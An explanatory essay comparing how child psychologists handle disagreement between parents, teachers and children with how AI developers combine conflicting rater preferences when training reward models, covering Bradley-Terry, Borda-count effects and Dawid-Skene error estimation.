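# Combining Human Feedback When Raters Systematically Disagree About the Same Behavior

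## How informants disagree about a child, and how reward models learn from raters

When several people describe the same behavior, their descriptions often differ, and much of the difference follows a pattern. For example, a teacher may report that a seven-year-old is disruptive, shouting out, leaving the seat and picking fights, while the parents fill in nearly the same questionnaire and report no particular trouble. Psychologists call a person who reports on someone's behavior from a particular position an informant, and they call the gap between reports an informant discrepancy. These gaps matter a good deal in child mental health. De Los Reyes (2011) pointed out in *Introduction to the Special Section* that clinicians had no definitive and affordable biological or behavioral marker for any mental disorder, so they relied on what parents, teachers and children told them.

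Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they ask people, called raters, to compare a language model's responses. A user might write that an employer has just turned them down. One response lists what to change before the next application, and the other offers sympathy and asks how the user is coping. The instructions tell raters to pick the more helpful response. One rater takes "helpful" to mean practical and picks the list, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the sympathy. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "helpful" to show how raters can apply different criteria under one label. The developer then has to train one model on two opposite judgments of the same pair of responses.

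Child psychologists have studied why informants disagree about a child for more than sixty years and have several rival methods for handling such disagreement. No known study has applied those methods to training AI systems from human judgments, so any lesson one field takes from the other is an inference.

### How large the disagreement is

The best-known figures come from a 1987 meta-analysis by Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell, which averaged the correlations between informants' reports on the same children across 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986. A correlation of 1 would mean that two informants' scores rise and fall together perfectly from child to child, and a correlation of 0 that one informant's score doesn't help predict the other's. The average correlation was .60 between informants of the same kind, such as two parents, but only .28 between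 informants of different kinds, such as a parent and a teacher, and .22 between children's reports on themselves and other people's reports on them.

The middle figure did not change despite better questionnaires and three decades of research. A second meta-analysis, in 2015, covered 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014 and again found .28 (recounted in De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022, *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*).

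Agreement varies with who reports and what they report on. *Informant gender and age differences* gives average correlations of .27 for parents with teachers, .25 for parents with their children and .20 for children with their teachers. Agreement was higher for children aged 6 to 11 than for those aged 12 to 16, and higher for externalizing problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, than for internalizing problems, such as anxiety and sadness. The difference between problem types is roughly what one would expect if informants disagree partly because they can't observe some problems directly, since they can see a child hit someone but can't see a child worry.

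Most early studies came from a few similar countries, so it was unclear whether low agreement was specific to, say, American schools. Rescorla, Bochicchio and colleagues (2014), in *Parent–Teacher Agreement on Children's Problems in 21 Societies*, tested this on 27,962 children, using 90 questions common to the parent and teacher forms. The correlation between parents and teachers averaged .26, ranging from .09 in Thailand to .49 in Denmark. It was .32 for externalizing problems and .21 for internalizing problems. A companion study of 27,861 adolescents, *Cross-informant agreement between parent-reported and adolescent self-reported problems in 25 societies*, found an average correlation of .41 between parents and adolescents. This is well above the .25 in the older literature, perhaps partly because the newer study compared only questions that both forms shared. De los Reyes, Lerner and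 colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interpretability of Subjective Assessments About Psychological Phenomena*, covered 314 studies from more than 30 countries and found that informants commonly disagreed, though less in "tighter" cultures, which have stronger social norms.

In the 21-society study, parents and teachers largely agreed as groups on which problems are common in children, but agreed much less about a particular child. Rescorla and colleagues averaged each question over all parents in a society and over all teachers, and the two lists of averages correlated at .77. When they instead correlated one parent's answers with one teacher's answers about the same child, the average correlation was .23. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by parents and teachers having different ideas of which problems are common, with parents ticking "argues a lot" and teachers ticking "poor school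 work" for almost everyone.

### What .28 means for one child

A correlation of .28 means that two sets of scores share about 8 percent of their variation (.28 squared). It also means that if a teacher scores a child one standard deviation above average, roughly in the top sixth of the class, the best guess for the parent's score is only .28 of a standard deviation above average, which is barely distinguishable from an ordinary child's score.

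If a parent and a teacher each judge which of two randomly chosen children has more problems, a correlation of .28 between their ratings implies that they will agree about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two informants of the same kind, whose ratings correlate at .60, would agree about 70 percent of the time. These percentages are approximate because they assume normally distributed scores, while real problem scores cluster near zero.

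Disagreement matters most for children near a clinical cutoff. Rescorla and colleagues counted a score as deviant if it was more than one standard deviation above the society's average, as about 16 percent of children's scores are. Only about a third of the children with deviant scores on the parent's form also had them on the teacher's form, and vice versa. In a school of 1,000 children, parents and teachers would each flag about 160, but they would agree on only about 50 of them. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 26. Parents and teachers are therefore picking up something in common, but a clinic that listened only to parents would miss most of the children whom teachers find worrying.

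The same study also reports that parents and teachers agreed on whether a child was deviant in 75 to 77 percent of cases, which is only slightly above chance. Two informants who each flagged 16 percent of children at random would agree about 73 percent of the time, because both would leave most children unflagged. Percentages of agreement for AI raters need the same caution wherever one answer is far more common than the other.

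### Who reports more

A correlation doesn't show whether one rater consistently scores higher than another. A teacher who scored every child exactly two points below the parents' score would still correlate with them perfectly. *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms* (Martinez, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined these differences in level using the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a long-running American project with 21 research sites. It compared reports on 11,832 young people, mostly between 10 and 14 years old, from the young people themselves, their caregivers and their teachers. The three forms shared 18 questions, which made up three scales, each running from 0 to 12.

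The young people reported more problems than caregivers or teachers did on all three scales. The gap with caregivers was widest for inattention, where young people's reports averaged 3.36 and caregivers' 2.20. The gap with teachers was about equally wide for inattention and externalizing problems. Caregivers reported more externalizing behavior than teachers did but less inattention, and the two groups reported almost the same level of internalizing problems.

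Informants often disagree even about ordinary behaviors that an adult could not easily overlook. For "restless or hyperactive", Martinez and colleagues report a mismatch rate of 55 percent between young people and caregivers and 56 percent between young people and teachers. For "can't concentrate for long", the rates were 49 and 50 percent. For "argues a lot", the rate was 53 percent between young people and teachers and 44 percent between caregivers and teachers, with caregivers reporting more.

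Small differences between informants' average scores become large differences in diagnosis rates when a cutoff is applied. With a threshold of 8 points on the internalizing scale, 3.09 percent of young people would qualify for a "diagnosis" by their own account, about twice the 1.51 percent who would qualify by their caregiver's. The gaps also widened with age, because self-reported scores rose through early adolescence while scores from caregivers stayed nearly flat and those from teachers fell.

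### From a rater's choice to a trained model

AI developers usually incorporate human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on these judgments to score AI responses, then use its scores to guide further training. To collect the judgments, they have a language model write two responses, A and B, to a prompt such as a question or request, and a rater says which is better. The training data consists of many thousands of these choices, though some developers ask raters to rate a single response instead.

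Choices are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, developers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score s and takes the chance of choosing A over B to be a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

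If the scores are equal, A has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73 percent, two points to 88 percent, and three points to 95 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances.

The scores come from a neural network, commonly a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that puts out a single number. The network reads the prompt and a response and returns s. Training adjusts it so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, added up over all comparisons:

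loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

Suppose the network currently puts A two points ahead. If the rater chose A, the loss is about 0.13 and the network hardly changes. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 2.13, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. After enough comparisons, the network can score responses no rater has seen. It is built to do this because the next stage needs a very large number of scores, and people are slow and expensive.

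In that stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from the starting model, because without it the model tends to produce odd responses that score well but read badly. A number called β (beta) sets the penalty's strength.

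Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. They used a known fact about the objective just described: its ideal solution gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(s/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the score gives

s(response) = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

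Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only probabilities that the language model itself can compute. Developers can put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the raters' choices in a single step. This method keeps the same assumption about how people choose but doesn't need a separate network.

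A complete record of one judgment would include the prompt, the two responses, the choice and the rater's identity. The score s, however, depends only on the prompt and the response. Fitting one model to all raters' judgments without recording who gave which is called pooling. If the two raters in the job-rejection example judge the same pair and choose opposite responses, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The same would be true if both raters had considered the responses equally good, but here each rater had a clear preference.

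The conflict is often hidden. Developers commonly collect only one judgment per pair to save money, so the practical rater's choice is recorded for one prompt and the sympathetic rater's for another, and the network is trained to produce scores that fit both. Some developers do collect several judgments per pair, but Ghafouri and colleagues say the usual practice is to train on the majority label and drop or down-weight the items on which raters disagree most. The resulting single score doesn't show whether raters disagreed.

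The mathematics allows a reward model's score to depend on the rater as well as the response, and some datasets keep the rater identifiers this would require. Leaving the rater out is a modelling decision, reasonable if disagreement is mostly noise but much less so if it is not.

### Four reasons why reports differ

The simplest source of disagreement is random error. A parent misreads a question, forgets an incident, or hesitates between "somewhat true" and "very true" and would decide differently next week. De Los Reyes (2013), in *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research*, distinguishes transient error, which comes from a passing state such as the informant's mood that day. People who rate AI responses can make the same errors, perhaps more often when a question is new to them. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip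 Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, and they suspect that some judgments of AI responses reflect opinions no firmer than those. Random errors tend to cancel out as reports accumulate.

Rater bias is a systematic distortion that comes from the person reporting rather than the behavior reported, so it does not cancel easily. The most studied example is the depression-distortion hypothesis, which holds that depressed parents notice and remember more of a child's bad moments. Martinez and colleagues found that caregivers with more depressive symptoms reported more problems than their children or the teachers did, but they acknowledge that these children may actually have had more problems. A rater who favors whichever AI response appears first on the screen would be biased in the same sense. If most raters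 share that habit, hiring more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Informants may also disagree because the child behaves differently in the settings where they see the child, in which case both may be right. Parents and teachers discipline in different ways, and a child who is teased by classmates at school may have no such trouble at home. Situational specificity is the view that these real differences in behavior explain part of the disagreement, though researchers still dispute how much they explain compared with bias. The parallel with AI is weakest here, because two raters who compare the same pair of responses read the same text, so differences in behavior can't explain their disagreement. The clinical case is closer to one in which raters judge a system after using it for different work, such as programming for one and advice about a divorce for the other.

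Informants can disagree about the same observed behavior because they apply different standards. De Los Reyes lists the threshold at which informants think a behavior calls for treatment as one way they differ. Rescorla and colleagues suggest that parents may set this threshold lower than teachers do because they lack a large group of other children for comparison. Differences in standards also seem central to disagreement among AI raters, most obviously over what counts as "helpful." Paired comparison removes one part of this disagreement. If a generous rater would give every response an extra point, that point cancels out when two responses are compared. However, a rater who cares more about warmth than accuracy will still choose differently from one with other priorities, and rescaling their scores will not remove that disagreement.

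Researchers cannot distinguish these four from a low correlation alone, because each of them lowers it. Asking the same person twice helps expose random error, but not the other three. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", for example, will consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. To separate bias from real differences in behavior, researchers need a criterion, which is an independent measure to check the reports against. Child psychologists can sometimes get one by observing the child, but it is harder to say what the criterion would be when raters are judging which of two replies is kinder.

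### Raters who can stand in for one another, and raters who cannot

Whether disagreement should be averaged away also depends on how the raters relate to one another. In 2008, Michael Eid and colleagues distinguished interchangeable raters from structurally different ones. Interchangeable raters come from one population and see the same thing, so one can replace another. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* gives the example of randomly chosen students who rate a professor's teaching. If one student is ill, another from the same lecture hall can take their place. In the sampling process described in *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, a researcher first draws the person to be rated and then draws several raters from the set that belongs to that person. The average over the whole set is meaningful, and each additional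 rater brings the estimate closer to it.

Structurally different raters have roles that give them different access to the behavior or different standards for judging it. A child's mother and teacher, for example, are not drawn from a common pool, and replacing the mother with a second teacher would lose whatever only the mother could see. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire*, a study of preschool behavior, treats mothers, fathers and teachers as fixed sources with only partly overlapping information about the child. An average of such reports is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because it depends on how many informants of each kind the researcher included. Two parents and one teacher give a different average from one parent and two teachers.

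The 1987 correlations are consistent with this, at .60 between informants in similar positions and .28 between informants in different ones. Even .60 is well below 1, so two parents are at best roughly interchangeable.

In AI, the same distinction would put crowd workers who were recruited from one pool and given the same instructions near the interchangeable end. A physician and a patient judging the same medical answer would be at the other end, because the physician can spot a wrong dose and the patient knows whether the explanation made sense. Most real groups of raters probably fall in between. A developer may recruit everyone through the same website and still get raters whose values divide them into camps, and the developer can't detect this from the recruitment procedure alone.

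### The rival approaches

The oldest approach is to average the reports or pool the judgments, on the expectation that individual errors will cancel and leave what the informants or raters have in common. Latent-truth methods assume an unobserved correct answer and estimate it together with each rater's typical errors, so that reliable raters count for more. Clinical researchers who doubt that a single answer is enough have proposed splitting several reports into three scores, for what the reports share (trait), how the settings differ (context) and how the viewpoints differ (perspective). In machine learning, others have the reward model learn a separate score, or an adjustment to a common one, for each person or group. Some researchers in both fields treat the disagreement itself as information. In the clinic it may help to predict how a child will fare, and in AI it may mark the responses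 on which a single score is least trustworthy.

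## The case for averaging

Researchers who average reports usually assume that every informant is trying to describe the same thing, such as how aggressive a child is, and that each report equals that shared value plus the informant's own error. Averaging cancels part of these errors but keeps the shared value. *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective* states that the most reliable source on a person's psychological characteristics is the combined judgment of the people who know them, rather than the person's own account or any other single account.

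Psychologists call the sum or average of several informants' ratings a composite score. A study of Detroit families, *Associations between neighborhood built, social, or toxicant conditions and child externalizing behaviors*, measured conduct problems and defiance this way. It averaged reports from up to four people per child (mother, father, teacher and the child) on the grounds that each adds valid information.

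*Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment using a multi-informant multi-generation family design* describes the drawbacks of the obvious alternatives to averaging. Researchers can analyze each informant's reports separately, but the results may conflict, and each finding holds only for one informant. They can also count a problem as present if any informant reports it (the "OR" rule) or only if all of them do (the "AND" rule). In the school of 1,000 children described earlier, where parents and teachers each flag 160 children and agree on 50, the OR rule would flag 270 children and the AND rule 50. Both rules also discard information about how severe a problem is.

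A composite avoids these extremes and requires no judgment about which informant to trust most. Committing to an average in advance also makes it harder for researchers to emphasize whichever result looks best among those for mothers, fathers and teachers.

### How much averaging helps

If each report is a shared value plus independent error, we can derive a formula for how much each extra report helps. Suppose scores on a single report have a variance of 1 across children. A share r of that variance comes from real differences in the shared value, and the remaining 1 − r comes from error. If the informants have nothing in common except the shared value, r is also the correlation between any two of their reports.

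Averaging k reports leaves the variance from the shared value at r. The errors are independent, so the variance of their average shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the shared value:

reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. For three informants whose reports correlate at .28, it gives a reliability of .84/1.56, or about .54. The average is nearly twice as reliable as a single report, but almost half of its variance is still error.

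| Reports averaged | Reliability if r = .28 | Reliability if r = .60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .28 | .60 |
| 2 | .44 | .75 |
| 3 | .54 | .82 |
| 5 | .66 | .88 |
| 10 | .80 | .94 |

The first few reports raise the reliability of the average most. When informants agree as little as parents and teachers do, it takes about ten reports to reach a reliability of .80. Few children have ten adults who know them well, but AI developers can hire more raters.

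In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. A single rating had a reliability of .59, and the average of 13 had a reliability of .95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from online workers. Agreement between the two sets was .57 for single ratings and .94 for averages. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how agreement rose as more ratings were averaged. However, the formula applies to averages of numerical ratings, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes. This matters for AI because raters often choose A or B instead of giving a number.

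The formula also works when raters agree poorly, but averaging only a few of them then gives low reliability. *Whose School Is Safe?*, which covers 63 education systems, found that one teacher's report on school safety correlated at only .20 with a colleague's at the same school. Schools had 1.9 responding teachers on average, for which the formula gives a reliability of about .33, close to the measured .31. These teachers had the same job in the same building, so a shared role does not guarantee much agreement.

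### What the formula counts as error

The formula treats everything that informants do not share as error. That is reasonable for a misread question, but less so for a teacher's accurate report of behavior that never happens at home. If one child is disruptive only at home and another only at school, their averages can be identical. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, object to composites for this reason, and they cite studies in which scores that kept some of the unshared information were more strongly related to outside measures. They think averaging is acceptable when its assumption fits the data. De Los Reyes and colleagues point out that many statistical models more elaborate than averaging make the same assumption.

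The Detroit study's reason for averaging does not fit well with the formula. If each informant adds valid information that the others lack, the formula treats some of that information as error.

The formula can also overstate how accurate an average is, because it counts everything the informants share as truth. Suppose a researcher averages reports from two parents, who correlate with each other at .60, and a teacher, who correlates with each parent at .28. The three correlations average .39, and the formula gives a reliability of .65, rather than the .54 it would give if all three were .28. Some of this gain may only reflect that both parents see the child at home, which makes the composite a better measure of behavior at home. A bias that both parents shared would raise the figure in the same way.

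### What pooled choices add up to

A pooled reward model would be a composite score for AI responses if raters gave each response a number for how much they valued it (its utility to them). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that fitting one score per response to such numbers by least squares recovers the average utility. Most reward models learn from choices between responses instead, and pooling choices produces something other than average utility.

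Their main theorem is that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a score named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival ranked lower. For AI responses, the equivalent is a response's average chance of winning a comparison:

Borda count of a = the average, over all other responses b, of P(a chosen over b)

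The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Under those conditions, one response gets a higher learned score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

This follows from the loss function. When training can no longer lower the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score is zero, which means that the response's average win rate according to the model equals its average win rate in the data. (Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which changes the equation slightly but not the ranking.) A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the scores rank responses by their actual average win rates. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay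 neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with, so the ranking of two responses can change when the developer adds a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example, here with the responses renamed X, Y and Z. Sixty percent of raters value X at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value Y at 3, and the other 10 percent, who all value X at 0, value Y at 1. Everyone values Z at 2. Raters always choose the response they value more.

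With only X and Y to compare, X wins 60 percent of the time and gets the higher score. Adding Z changes the order:

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Y | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 2.8 |
| Z | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 2.0 |

Y now comes first because it beats Z so easily, although no rater has changed their mind. X still beats each of the others head to head and has by far the highest mean utility.

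The ranking also depends on how often each response appears. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool, X comes first when Z makes up less than a quarter of the pool, and Y comes first when Z makes up more. In practice a language model usually writes the responses, so the ranking depends partly on what that model tends to write.

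In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) produced such a change in a simulation. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave its highest scores to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, it gave its highest scores to those about art. Giving less weight to descriptions that closely resembled others largely removed the problem. The simulation used a single prompt, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

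Pooling prevents a developer from picking a favored rater, but raters can still exploit a Borda count by voting strategically. In the example with X, Y and Z, X's supporters prefer Y to Z. If slightly more than one rater in ten, all of them supporters of X, falsely chose Z over Y, Y's average win rate would fall below 60 percent and X would return to first place.

### How noise reveals strength of preference

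Even with only two responses, the one most raters choose can have the lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions, where most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B explains it. Sixty percent of raters mildly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0. The other 40 percent need the money and value A at 0 and B at 3.

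The mean utility of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so B is better on average. But if everyone always chooses the response they value more, A wins 60 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score. A vote for B counts the same whether the rater values B at 3 or at 300, so the strength of the minority's preference has no effect.

No algorithm can fix this if such choices are its only data. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, all raters value one response at 0, while half value another at 3 and half at −1. The second response is better on average. If its values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but the raters would still split evenly, so the data would look the same.

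Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and this can help. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities. Raters in the majority, for whom A leads by one point, choose A 73 percent of the time. Raters in the minority, for whom A trails by three points, choose A only 5 percent of the time. The pooled chance of choosing A is

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.46

B now wins, in agreement with the average utilities. People often choose against a mild preference but rarely against a strong one, so the consistency of their choices reflects the strength of their preferences. Averaging is usually justified as a way to remove noise, but here the noise carries the information that makes the pooled result correct.

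The correction is only partial, because the reward model puts B ahead by 0.17 points while the true gap in mean utility is 0.6. The logistic curve also flattens, so if the minority valued B at 30 instead of 3, the pooled chance of choosing A would fall only from 46 to 44 percent. More careful raters can make the result worse. If every rater became twice as sensitive to differences in utility, A would win again, with 53 percent of choices.

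The correction also assumes that all raters are equally noisy, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) identifies as an assumption of the plain Bradley-Terry model. Choices alone can't show whether a rater judges more consistently or has a stronger preference. If the minority valued B at only 1 but were three times as sensitive to differences as the majority, their choices would stay the same and B would still win, even though A would now be better on average, by 0.6 to 0.4.

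In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the result can get when raters are noisy in this way. Suppose a rater would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1 percent of the time. If the developer draws the responses in each pair independently and puts no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point, their bound guarantees that pooled training achieves at least about 18 percent of the best possible average utility. Without noise, there is no such guarantee. At the 1 percent noise level, no method that uses only one choice per person can guarantee more than about 43 percent when there are many possible responses. A method that looks for responses that hold up well against any rival, instead of scoring each one, reaches that limit.

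These are worst cases, not predictions, but they get worse for pooled training under more realistic conditions. When the developer keeps the language model close to its starting point, as is usual, the possible loss grows exponentially as raters become more consistent. The possible loss has no upper limit when the developer draws correlated responses for each pair.

### Why developers pool anyway

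Defenders of pooling can reply that these examples involve raters who differ systematically, while averaging is meant for interchangeable ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training does rank responses by average utility if each person's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response (given a mild condition on the distribution's shape). The college example violates both assumptions, because raters disagree more about B than about A and those who like one dislike the other. For a question about which of two summaries is clearer, the assumptions may be close enough to true. Wong and Paritosh note that most projects using paid online workers treat them as interchangeable, though a developer still has to check that they are.

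Average utility is not obviously the right target either. Borda counts give less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score, so that developers can at least see where hidden differences matter.

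A more practical defense is that developers often lack the data to model raters in more detail. Procaccia and colleagues say that researchers usually fit a single model because it is simple and because the algorithm has no information about how many raters there are. Gölz and colleagues add that if users are anonymous and each makes only one choice, developers cannot sort them into groups and estimate separate scores for each group.

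Even with rater identifiers, a richer model can overfit, treating chance patterns as real ones. If 1,000 raters have no preference between practical and sympathetic answers, and each judges four pairs containing one of each, about 125 of them will pick the same style all four times by luck. A model with separate scores for every rater could treat those 125 as having firm tastes, unless it pulls the scores of raters with little data toward the common score.

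## The case for estimating a hidden true answer and each rater's errors

Averaging ratings gives careful and careless raters the same weight. It also leaves each rater's bias in the result, so a child rated by two strict teachers looks worse than the same child rated by two lenient ones. Latent-truth methods try to correct both problems by estimating each rater's typical errors along with the hidden correct answers.

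Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates in patient records even when nobody knew the true answer. In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. One rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated each form once. The ratings often conflicted. For example, Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4, and the data don't show which was right.

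### How the algorithm works

The Dawid-Skene model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the class prior π(t), the share of items whose true answer is t, such as the share of patients who truly belong in category 2. The second is a confusion matrix C for each rater, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true answer is t, so every row sums to 1. When Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted the model to the same data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the first anaesthetist's row for category 1 was .86, .10, .02 and .02. By this estimate, the anaesthetist would rate a true category 1 patient correctly 86 percent of the time and put the patient in category 2 another 10 percent of the time.

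The model assumes that raters err independently of one another, given the true answer. If rater 1 gives an item the label y₁, rater 2 gives it y₂, and so on, the probability of all the labels on that item is

P(labels) = sum over every possible truth t of π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × ...

Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset for a given prior and set of confusion matrices. The aim is to find the prior and matrices that maximize it.

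A researcher who knew the true answers could fill in each rater's confusion matrix by counting the rater's mistakes, and one who knew the confusion matrices could calculate the probable answers with Bayes' rule. Since neither is known, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a rough guess at the answers, commonly the share of votes for each label, and then alternates between estimating the matrices and updating the answers.

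The expectation step computes the probability γ(t) of each possible truth for each item, using the current prior and matrices:

γ(t) = π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × ... / (the same product summed over all possible truths)

The maximization step updates the prior and matrices, treating those probabilities as fractional counts:

π(t) = the average of γ(t) over all items

C(t, k) for one rater = the sum of γ(t) over items the rater labelled k / the sum of γ(t) over all items the rater labelled

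Suppose the current estimate gives patient 3 a 40 percent chance of being in category 1 and a 60 percent chance of being in category 2. The third anaesthetist put this patient in category 1. That rating adds 0.4 to this anaesthetist's count of category 1 patients rated correctly and 0.6 to the count of category 2 patients mistaken for category 1.

Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No round lowers the likelihood, so the algorithm reaches a local maximum, though not always the global one.

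The algorithm learns from the pattern of agreement between raters, and two raters don't provide enough information. With yes/no labels, two raters can produce four patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns must sum to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns (one for the prior and two error rates per rater). Three raters can produce eight patterns, which supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers because the error rates of two fallible observers can't be estimated. Even with three, the model would fit the data equally well if "yes" and "no" swapped meanings throughout, so researchers must also assume that raters are mostly right.

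### Why a harsh rater can still be informative

Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to 3,689 teeth that five dentists had judged from X-rays as healthy or decayed. On 789 of the teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. The first four were highly accurate on healthy teeth but less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognizing decayed teeth than healthy ones.

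It would be a mistake to discard such a rater. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of teeth are decayed. Two cautious dentists each report decay in 60 percent of decayed teeth and 2 percent of healthy ones. A third, eager dentist reports it in 95 percent of decayed teeth but also in 30 percent of healthy ones. The expectation step then gives these results:

| First cautious dentist | Second cautious dentist | Eager dentist | Probability of decay |
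|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | healthy | decayed | 12% |
| decayed | healthy | healthy | 18% |
| decayed | healthy | decayed | 91% |

When only the eager dentist reports decay, that report counts for little. But when the cautious dentists disagree with each other, the probability of decay is 91 percent if the eager dentist reports it and 18 percent if not. The eager dentist's verdict of "decayed" multiplies the odds of decay by about 3 (.95/.30), while "healthy" divides them by 14 (.70/.05), because a dentist who reports decay so readily rarely misses it.

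The same reasoning applies to a teacher who finds most children disruptive or a rater who calls most AI responses unhelpful. Their approval is much stronger evidence than their complaints. Only a rater whose answers don't depend on the truth, such as one who reports decay in every tooth, has no effect on the estimate.

### Overconfidence in small datasets

This flexibility requires a lot of data. With five raters and four categories, the confusion matrices have 60 free probabilities and the prior has three, all estimated from 315 ratings. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* points out that most of Dawid and Skene's probabilities for individual patients were 0 or 1, which is hard to believe given how much the anaesthetists disagreed. Patient 36 had a 100 percent probability of belonging in category 4, although patient 11 was the only one all five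 anaesthetists placed there. The data therefore held very little information about how well anyone recognized category 4.

Pullin and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a weak starting assumption about each rater, equivalent to roughly eight earlier ratings per category, 60 percent of them correct. Patient 36's most probable category changed from 4 to 3, and Patient 3's probability of belonging in category 2 fell from 100 percent in the 1979 analysis to 60 percent. They also describe a hierarchical version of the model that pools information across raters, which moves the estimate for a rater with few ratings toward what is typical of the group.

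The 1979 analysis also treated the first anaesthetist's three ratings as independent. Someone who rates the same form three times will probably repeat some mistakes, so those ratings deserve less weight than three from different people.

### Applying the model to preference labels

The Dawid-Skene model comes from medical statistics, and AI researchers have applied it directly to preference data. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training treats a 3-2 vote between two responses the same as a 5-0 vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), labels each judgment "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and uses EM as above to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater. A rater who dislikes committing would have a high probability of answering "tie" even when the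 inferred truth is A or B.

RGPO trains on the most probable label for each comparison and drops the comparison if that label is a tie. It also gives each rater a reliability score, which is the average of the three diagonal entries in the rater's matrix. These scores determine how much each remaining comparison counts in training. Ignoring tie votes, let p be the share of votes for A after weighting each vote by the rater's reliability. Then

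entropy H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

consistency s = 1 − H

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ)), with λ = 1 by default

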